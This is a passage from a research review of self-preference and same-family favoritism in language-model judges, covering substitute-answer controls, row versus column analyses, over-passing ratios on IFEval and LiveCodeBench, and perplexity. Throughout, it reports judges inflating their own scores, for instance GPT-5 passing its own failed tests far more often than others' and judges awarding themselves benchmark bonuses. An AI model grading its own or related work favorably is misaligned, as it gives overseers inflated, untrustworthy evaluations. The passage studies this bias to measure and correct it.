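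With the control, hardly any of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent favoritism against Mistral-7B on MATH500 depended on who wrote the answer. When Mistral was right, Qwen's preference for its own wrong answers was 99.6%, and its preference for other models' wrong answers was 94.7%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two figures were 96.5% and 57.7%, which means much more of the preference was specific to Qwen's own answers.

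Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies this way, including those by Mahbub and Feng and by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. They calculate that the control explains 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In their main table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset still show significant self-preference.

The 89.6% reduction is measured from the whole probability that a judge gives its own losing answers, so a judge that picks at random starts with 50% "self-preference", all of which the control explains. The figure also matches a simple average over 50 of the 54 combinations, leaving out four from summarization experiments in which no self-preference survived. A combination with 20 wrong answers counts as much in this average as one with over 2,000. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers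 other models' wrong answers to its own. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Among the 28 combinations that stayed significant, the control explains about 75%.

### What survives

| Dataset | Judges with significant self-preference | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 5 of 8 | 22.9 points (Gemma-2-9B) |
| German-to-English translation | 3 of 3 | 8.1 (Gemma-2-9B) |
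| TruthfulQA | 3 of 3 | 12.3 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 1 of 3 | 6.5 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| MATH500 | 2 of 11 | 20.0 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| MMLU | 7 of 11 | 23.3 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| MBPP+ | 7 of 11 | 10.3 (Qwen2.5-72B) |

The effect nearly disappears on math but not on MMLU, even though both have answer keys. On MMLU, all five Qwen2.5 models kept a significant excess, rising from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer certain styles of argument learned in post-training, which could influence their verdicts on multiple-choice explanations.

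A judge may still be biased after its result loses significance, especially on MATH500, where the larger judges made few mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points there just missed the threshold (p = 0.051), with only 29 wrong answers to test. On the other hand, two or three of the 54 tests could be significant at the 5% level by chance. QuALITY is also a weak test of the finding about larger judges, because DeepSeek-V3 was only a rival there, not a judge.

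A model's self-preference also varies across benchmarks and studies. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, 9.0 on MBPP+ and −3.8 on MATH500. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality, it favored other models' answers over its own, with a bias of −0.151. They guarded against incompetent judges differently, by first requiring each model to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large quality gap. This screens out generally poor judges, but a judge can pass and still fail on questions it cannot solve.

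Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of what the control removes to uncertainty. Their evidence is that judges with high entropy on their own wrong answers also had high entropy on the substitutes. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50–50 vote and 0 for a certain one, but it doesn't show which answer the judge favors. Votes of 0.6 and 0.4 for an answer both have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a judge could lean toward its own answers and away from others' without any change in entropy. Uncertainty also doesn't describe the Mistral-7B case, where Qwen was almost sure that the wrong answer was better, whoever wrote it.

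### Are the substitute answers equally bad?

As noted above, a judge's own wrong answers may be less bad than the substitutes. This should be more likely for strong judges than for weak ones. Most models that fail the same question as Qwen2.5-72B are weaker than it is, because few models in the pool are stronger. Its substitutes are therefore likely to be worse than its own answers, which inflates the excess. Many of a weak judge's substitutes come from stronger models, which lowers its excess. The excess could therefore grow with model size, and be negative for some small models, even if no judge favored itself.

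Roytburg and colleagues reply that a strong model shares fewer failures with a weak judge, so it supplies fewer substitutes. Judges and their substitutes had similar win rates (a correlation of 0.85), which supports this but doesn't show that the individual answers are equally good.

They also ran two stricter versions of the control on the math, knowledge and code questions. One used only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. The other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points, plus or minus one standard error:

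| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −9.6 ± 1.6 | −9.1 ± 2.4 | −4.6 ± 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 ± 1.4 | −4.8 ± 2.1 | −6.1 ± 1.0 |

Roytburg and colleagues consider the three versions consistent, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. With substitutes of similar accuracy, the excess shrinks for all three large judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B remains about two standard errors above zero. Gemma-2-9B's deficit also halves, as one would expect if mismatched ability caused part of it, though Llama-3.2-3B's does not. The first column is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where Qwen2.5-72B's excess on the same three datasets averages 16.5 points. The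 evidence for self-preference in Qwen2.5-72B is fairly good, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Shared mistakes and related models

A judge can also prefer its own wrong answer because it would give the same answer again. Suppose a judge picks C on a multiple-choice question when the correct option is B. When it compares the two answers, it will tend to vote for C regardless of which model gave it. If the substitute also chose C, the control subtracts this preference completely.

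Shared mistakes of this kind are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

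Whether the control should remove this preference depends on the purpose of the measurement. It should when the aim is to test whether judges respond to authorship, since the judge would vote for C under any name. But the preference still distorts benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues had each model judge other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A judge's own answers benefit most from this, because they match its mistakes more closely than any other model's answers do.

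In the same-wrong-answer column of the table above, the judge's answer and the substitute reach the same wrong result and differ only in their reasoning and wording. Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B still show a clear excess there, so agreement with the final answer can't fully explain it.

If the substitute comes from the judge's own model family, favoritism toward the family can hide most of the judge's favoritism toward itself. Suppose a judge scores its own wrong answers 0.60, a sibling model's 0.58 and an unrelated model's 0.45. The measured excess is 0.02 with the sibling as the substitute and 0.15 with the unrelated model.

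Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by removing all substitutes from the judge's own family. The average excess rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points, a very small change in the expected direction. The average covers judges with positive and negative results, so it could hide larger changes for individual models.

Removing models from the judge's own family still leaves unrelated models that resemble the judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had models check solutions to problems and found that they accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the checker accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. A substitute from another company can therefore benefit from some of the same favoritism, and subtracting its votes makes self-preference look smaller than it is. Weak substitutes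 cause the opposite error, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues show why the distinction matters for newer models. On average, their eight judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A model with a mistaken belief about a drug would repeat it in its answer and then rank that answer highly, while judges without the belief would not. Testing whether the preference comes from the belief or from authorship would require the model to rank another model's answer containing the same mistake.

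## Favoritism toward models of the same family

Related models can share mistaken beliefs and stylistic habits, so a judge that favors its own answers may also favor theirs. Benchmark designers can easily keep a judge from grading its own answers, but keeping it from grading those of related models is harder, partly because it isn't always clear which models are related.

### What makes two models a family

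Most studies define a model family by its series name, such as Llama or Qwen, or by its developer. Models grouped this way may share a base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training. They may also have been trained on the same data, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. Sometimes they have little in common except the developer.

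These connections also exist between models from different companies. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models that can read images, including LLaVA-OneVision. That model was trained partly on data that an earlier LLaVA model generated, and its language component is Alibaba's Qwen2, so it belongs to two families.

Other connections between models are not public. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no public statement linking the two. By the same measure, a Llama 3.1 model and the related Llama 3.2 vision model agreed on 97%.

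### Rows and columns

Awuni and colleagues ran the most direct test of family favoritism, using four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the four families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

An answer scores 1 point for a win, half a point for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A family's "support" from a judge is its average score over all its comparisons. The two answers' scores in each comparison add up to 1, so every judge's support averages 0.5 across the four families.

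The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. The simplest way to look for favoritism is to compare the values within a row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. In this comparison, the Qwen judge appears heavily biased toward its own family and the Yi judge appears nearly neutral.

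But Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the study, and Yi's were the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544 and Yi only 0.421. Reading down a column keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Row difference | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
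| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 (rounded) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen and Yi turn out to have the same lift. A little algebra shows why the row misleads. Split each cell of the grid into three parts:

support = 0.5 + strength of the candidate family + extra from this judge

Strength is how far the family's average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5. The extras sum to zero along every row and down every column. For a family and its own judge, this gives

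row difference = 4/3 × (strength + extra)

column difference = 4/3 × extra

Qwen's strength is 0.063, which adds 0.084 to its row difference. Yi's is −0.060, which subtracts 0.080 from its row difference and hides its judge's favoritism. Across the four families, the row difference correlated at 0.95 with a standard measure of candidate strength, while the column difference correlated at −0.24.

Strengths sum to zero over the four families, so both methods give the same average lift, 6.7 percentage points. The row method's only error is in how it divides that lift among the families. All four column differences are statistically significant, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

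The 6.7-point lift is slightly larger than what a typical judge adds for its own family. A judge that gives its own family more must give the other three families less, which lowers the averages in their columns. If each of the four judges added 5 points for its own family, the lift would be 6.7 points.

### How far the result can be trusted

Like the rank bias in the medical study, the column comparison holds the answers fixed but can't show whether a family's own judge or the other three judges are right.

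Awuni and colleagues tried to settle this with human labels. Two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and they agreed on 266 (a kappa of 0.48). The researchers had already excluded a third annotator, who agreed poorly with the other two. On the 248 pairs that the researchers could match to verdicts from all four judges, a judge's odds of favoring an answer were 1.45 times as high when the answer came from its own family. The figure was 1.47 when the regression also included the human verdict.

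They take this as evidence that quality doesn't explain the favoritism, but the design nearly guaranteed that result. All four judges rated the same pairs, and each pair had a single human verdict, so the human verdicts can't explain differences between judges. Checking how often each judge agrees with people when its own family's answer is the worse one would be more informative.

Other checks support the direction of the effect more than its size. The lift was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Excluding the Qwen judge cut it to 3.7 points, while excluding any other judge kept it between 7.1 and 9.1. Using only pairs on which a judge chose the same answer in both orders raised it to 21.1 points. This restriction removes the forced ties, but it also changes the mix of judges, because Gemma reversed its choice on 78.8% of pairs and few of its verdicts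 remain.

In a replication, the smaller model from each family judged the same answers, and the lift was 6.6 points. This lift may reflect self-preference rather than same-family favoritism. The study lists only two models per family and states that no judge grades its own output, which suggests that the larger models judged answers by the smaller ones in the original experiment. If so, the smaller models graded their own answers in the replication.

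All of these models date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended requests in English. Evidence on newer models comes from the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, which included two models from each of four companies. On average, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Half of the rankings in that average are judges' rankings of their own answers, so the study doesn't separate self-preference from favoritism toward the other model in the family.

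The published averages allow an estimate of how much siblings favor each other's answers. Let s be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where judges from other families put it, and let t be the same figure for its sibling's ranking of that answer. The family average is (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares a model with all seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2, so on average siblings favored an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. If siblings had ranked answers the way judges from other families did, the family average would have been only about 0.6.

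### Family favoritism in scores

When judges score answers instead of comparing or ranking them, differences in strictness can also distort comparisons between the scores that different judges give the same model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored descriptions written by four models. GPT-5.4 scored its own descriptions 0.10 lower than Gemini did (0.48 against 0.58), but it also scored Claude's 0.09 lower (0.59 against 0.68), so the gap on its own descriptions may mostly reflect stricter scoring overall.

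In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which corrects for the judge's strictness and the answer's quality, GPT and Claude judges gave extra points to other models in their families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such effect.

As with self-bias, noise in the human ratings could explain part of this pattern, since the two weakest models in the study were a Llama and a Mistral. But the family effect persisted in the same robustness checks, which makes this explanation less likely.

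Koyama and colleagues also corrected for strictness and quality in a study of image captions. Each of their twelve models captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores. They averaged the scores for each combination of judge and caption writer. They then standardized the averages for each judge, to remove differences in strictness, and standardized the results for each writer, to remove differences in caption quality. A final value of +1 means a judge scored a writer one standard deviation higher than the twelve judges did on average.

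Every model favored its own captions. Four of the models contain a Qwen language model, and nine of the twelve favoritism values between different members of this group were positive. That was the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later LLaVA models, with values of 1.40 and 1.30. These values measure how unusual a judge is compared with the other eleven, not how many points its favoritism adds to a score.

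Family favoritism does not appear in every test. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave their smaller siblings win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its sibling a win rate 2.8 points lower. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by those models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two from the same company, chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than their general tendencies predicted. That difference is well within chance, and a single pair of models can't rule out favoritism.

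Many checks on newer judges include only one model per family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusts for strictness and response quality and reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward their own "family". Since each family has only one member, this measures self-preference.

### Judges favor models that make similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set family names aside and measured how alike two models are from their answers to multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement would be a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

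CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. To get chance agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. Two unrelated models with these averages, each spreading the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options, would agree at the rate

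chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each with two options. The first option is correct on question 1, and the second is correct on question 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

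Observed agreement is 0.61. Both models give the right option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and values near 1 mean they make nearly the same mistakes with the same confidence.

To test judges, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

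Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice form of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

The pattern extended beyond models of the same family, as all nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this could reflect ability, since weak models resemble strong judges less, so Goel and colleagues computed partial correlations that controlled for each model's accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma 2 judges. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy does not explain.

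This control for accuracy is imperfect because it comes from the multiple-choice form, while the judges marked free-form answers. The link is still unsurprising, since judges tend to accept mistakes they would also make. That mechanism applies to questions with right answers and may explain less of the favoritism on open-ended prompts like those of Awuni and colleagues.

### Is family the cause?

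In the studies by Ansari et al., Spiliopoulou et al. and Koyama et al., judges favored answers from models of their own family without seeing any model names. The favoritism must therefore come from some property of the text that models in a family share. Which property that is remains an open question.

One possible explanation for this favoritism is that models of the same family make similar mistakes, but family is only loosely related to how similar two models' mistakes are. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers 2.2 points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a larger rise in agreement, 5.5 points. Goel and colleagues also found, in a set of 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even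 across developers. As models improve, a judge from another company may therefore become less independent of the models it grades.

Awuni and colleagues tested two other kinds of similarity. General similarity in meaning and style did not predict support, but how predictable the judge found an answer did. Accounting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

LLaVA-1.5 favored captions from the newer LLaVA-OneVision, even though the two use different language models and image encoders. Koyama and colleagues suspect that inherited training data is responsible, because LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained it partly on data from the LLaVA line. This is only one pair of models, and nobody has retrained LLaVA-OneVision without that data to see whether the preference disappears.

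A broader test would check whether a judge still favors models of its own family over other models that are equally similar to the judge. Goel and colleagues' regression includes similarity and accuracy but not family, and they caution that their correlations don't establish a cause. To establish one, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and there is no standard way to do that.

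Some cases of favoritism may stay unexplained because developers don't publish enough about their models. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favored each other's captions. They can't tell whether the two models learned from overlapping data or have similar designs, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data or design.

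## How the bias differs between comparisons, scores and rubrics

Most of the favoritism described so far comes from judges that compare or rank answers. Rubric grading might reduce it, and Pombal and colleagues were the first to test this. They used twelve models as both candidates and judges: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models, three sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

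### The over-passing ratio

A rubric judge favors a candidate when it passes a criterion that the answer fails. For one judge and one candidate,

over-passing rate = failed criteria the judge marks as met / all criteria the candidate failed

A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so Pombal and colleagues divide:

over-passing ratio = rate for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models

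"Unrelated" models are those outside the judge's own family, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In an invented example, a judge wrongly passes 15 of the 50 criteria that its own answers fail (30%). It also wrongly passes 20 of the 100 criteria that unrelated model A fails (20%) and 60 of the 200 that unrelated model B fails (30%). The average for the unrelated models is 25%, so the ratio is 30/25 = 1.2.

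### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, most of them only slightly. These are the results for seven of them:

| Judge | Own failed criteria it passed | Average rate for unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.47 |
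| GPT-oss-120B | 21 of 87 (24.1%) | 18.5% | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 of 67 (79.1%) | 70.6% | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94 of 99 (94.9%) | 87.6% | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 141 of 143 (98.6%) | 95.8% | 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 36.6% | 0.98 |

GPT-5 has the highest ratio, but it is based on only 32 of the model's own failures. GPT-5 passed seven of them, and would have passed about five if it had judged them the way it judged other models' failures. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Among the largest models of the five families, only Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B have intervals entirely above 1.

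Gemma 3 4B passes almost everything, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed its own outputs on every criterion they failed. Its verdicts were 89% accurate, but the candidates met about 90% of the criteria, so always answering "met" would have been about as accurate.

### Programming tests

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria are tests that a program should pass. The ratios are much more spread out:

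| Judge | Rate for its own failed tests | Average rate for unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

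GPT-5 and Claude Haiku wrongly passed the same share of their own failed tests, but GPT-5 hardly ever made this mistake for unrelated models. Its ratio of the two error rates, own to unrelated, is therefore twelve times as high as Claude Haiku's. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger gap between the two rates than GPT-oss-120B (19.9 percentage points versus 16.6), but a far lower ratio.

A ratio of 20 also affects a benchmark score less than one might expect. GPT-5 failed only 337 of roughly 5,800 tests. Wrongly judging 128 of those failures as passes raises its own pass rate by 2.2 points, if it doesn't also judge any passes as failures.

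The published interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats every test as independent. The tests come from only 177 problems, with about 33 tests each, and a program that fails one test often fails others for the same reason.

### Are strong models' errors harder to spot?

A strong model's wrong answers may be less obviously wrong than those of weaker models, so GPT-5 could wrongly pass its own failures more often even without favoritism. Consistent with this, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests more often than its own, with a ratio of 8.95 against 5.97.

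Pombal and colleagues confirm that the difference in difficulty exists. They measured how accurately the twelve judges, on average, graded each program. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on programs where this accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. They then recalculated the ratios within bands of similar accuracy:

| Judge | All programs | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
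|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.05 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

Most judges still have ratios above 1 in most bands, though many of the individual figures are imprecise. Gemma 3 12B looked unbiased overall, but its ratio is above 1 in all four bands, probably because its failures tend to be easy to spot, which lowered its overall ratio. The objection is partly right for GPT-5, whose ratio is lower within every band than overall. GPT-5 caught all of its roughly 70 failures in the easiest band, and its favoritism appears on failures that the other judges also struggle to spot.

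Another check used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. The tests were the same for both models, but the bugs could differ because each model wrote its own program. The check also can't rule out that GPT-5 repeated a mistake, such as misreading the problem both when writing the program and when grading it. One version of the substitute-answer control described earlier addresses this by matching wrong answers, but programs are harder to match.

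### Comparing the formats

To compare formats, Pombal and colleagues had the nine open-weight models judge the IFEval answers in four ways. The judge checked one criterion at a time, checked all the criteria in one call, gave a direct score (the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3"), or picked the better of two answers. The judge saw the criteria in all four formats.

The researchers converted all the results into pairwise outcomes, so an answer scoring 3/3 beats one scoring 2/3. They counted an error whenever an answer that should have lost won or tied. By this measure, pairwise comparison showed much more self-preference than rubric grading or direct scoring, which were about equal. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than checking all the criteria together, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away.

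Some of the gap may come from how the ratio is calculated. In one-criterion grading, 88% to 98% of the judges' errors in favor of their own answers were ties that should have been losses. A judge that passes too many criteria gives both answers full marks, whoever wrote them. These ties also raise the error rate for unrelated models, which pulls the ratio toward 1. A pairwise judge that calls fewer ties could get a higher ratio from the same number of extra errors.

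A real difference is also plausible. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees two side by side. Comparisons could also increase the bias without any such recognition if they give more weight to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding superficial features that the judge liked reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which wordiness and tone influenced comparisons more than separate scores, for human judges as well as models. A slight preference for a familiar style can decide a close comparison but may be too weak to change a clear "not met" to "met" on a rubric.

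Yang and colleagues argue that separate scoring has its own weakness, a halo effect in which one appealing feature can raise an answer's scores for accuracy, depth and clarity together. They had judges choose between two answers on each of five qualities and go with the majority of those choices, which reduced self-preference in four biased models. But the baseline figures they cite for these models match their earlier results from single overall comparisons. The experiment therefore seems to compare two kinds of pairwise judging, and provides little evidence about scoring.

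In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, each judge scored and ranked the same eight answers in a single call. All eight judges favored themselves in the rankings, while the bias in their scores ranged from −0.75 to +0.67 on a 5-point scale. The format may not explain all of this difference, because raw scores also reflect how strict each judge is. In a second experiment with simulated patient conversations, the average score bias was positive after the researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale. Including scoring criteria in the prompt did little to reduce the rank bias when judges saw all the answers together. The average bias was 1.26 places when the researchers removed the criteria for 100 of the medical questions, compared with 1.22 in the main experiment.

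Reliability also matters when choosing a format. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how reliably a single judge can tell candidates apart, where 1 is perfect. With unlimited questions, pairwise judging reaches 0.986, while scoring levels off at 0.623 with a generic rubric and 0.798 with the prompt written for MT-Bench. The pairwise judge favored the first answer by 8.6 points on average, so the 0.986 figure depends on showing each pair in both orders.

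### Medical criteria without an answer key

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference judgment: GPT-oss-120B and the largest Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Claude models in the study.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54. The Claude judges were slightly below 1, and the two Llama judges were well below it, at 0.80 and 0.71. The ratios also depend on the reference. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00 when its own vote counted toward the majority and 1.26 when the researchers left out its family. GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 in the same test.

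To measure the effect on benchmark scores, the researchers took the difference between a judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all models. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Bonuses of this size could change the order of the top models in a ranking.

Poor judging alone probably doesn't explain the bonus Gemma 3 4B gave itself. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will overrate weak models, and Gemma 3 4B is fairly weak. But the two Llama models had even lower reference scores, and it gave them bonuses of only 1.6 and 0.5 points, compared with 8.5 for Gemma 3 12B and 5.8 for Gemma 3 27B.

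Five of the twelve judges, including the two larger Gemma models, scored themselves lower than this adjustment would predict. Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 points, but that is weak evidence of favoritism because five judges from other families gave it more.

Pombal and colleagues also used a regression to find which criteria made a judge more likely to overrate its own answers in particular. Negative criteria, such as "is overly verbose", raised the odds slightly, by 8%. They suggest that judges are more reluctant to penalize their own faults than to credit their own merits. The odds roughly doubled for criteria in the emergency referral and global health themes. They rose more than sixfold for the communication theme, but the interval is so wide (1.1 to 38) that the size of the effect is very uncertain. A criterion's length made no clear difference.

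### Rubrics that include the answer

Rubrics differ in how much they leave the judge to decide. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested judges on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, using the official answers and marking criteria where available. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers at three levels of reasoning effort and graded all of them.

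| Judge | Average mark for Luna's answers | Average mark for Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher than its own, while Sonnet scored its own answers only 0.003 higher than Luna's, so there is no sign of self-preference. The test is small, and average scores were near 0.87, so the judges had few failures to overlook.

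Lin then regraded 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer, where there was one, barely changed the judges' agreement. Removing the official answer as well cut their agreement score from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised the marks by 0.074. A judge on LiveCodeBench is closer to this last case, because it has to work out for itself whether the program is right. That may be why GPT-5 favored itself so strongly there, but Lin does not report self-preference for the stripped-down rubrics, which would test this directly.

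## Familiar text and low perplexity as an explanation

Familiarity is one possible reason why judges favor their own answers and those of related models. A judge may give higher ratings to text it can easily predict, and it can usually predict its own text very easily.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A program feeds the text to the model one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

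perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Awuni and colleagues found that their judges gave tokens an average (natural) log-probability of −0.69 when reading answers from their own family and −1.38 when reading answers from other families. A model would get about the same averages if it gave every token a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The corresponding perplexities are about 2 and 4. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had faced a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step.

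A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it and on the context before it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored short stories without the writing prompt. One "story" was the single word "Silence", which had an average log-probability of −6.2 per token, a perplexity of about 490. Very short texts had high perplexity only because the model lacked the context to predict them, so they put the prompt back.

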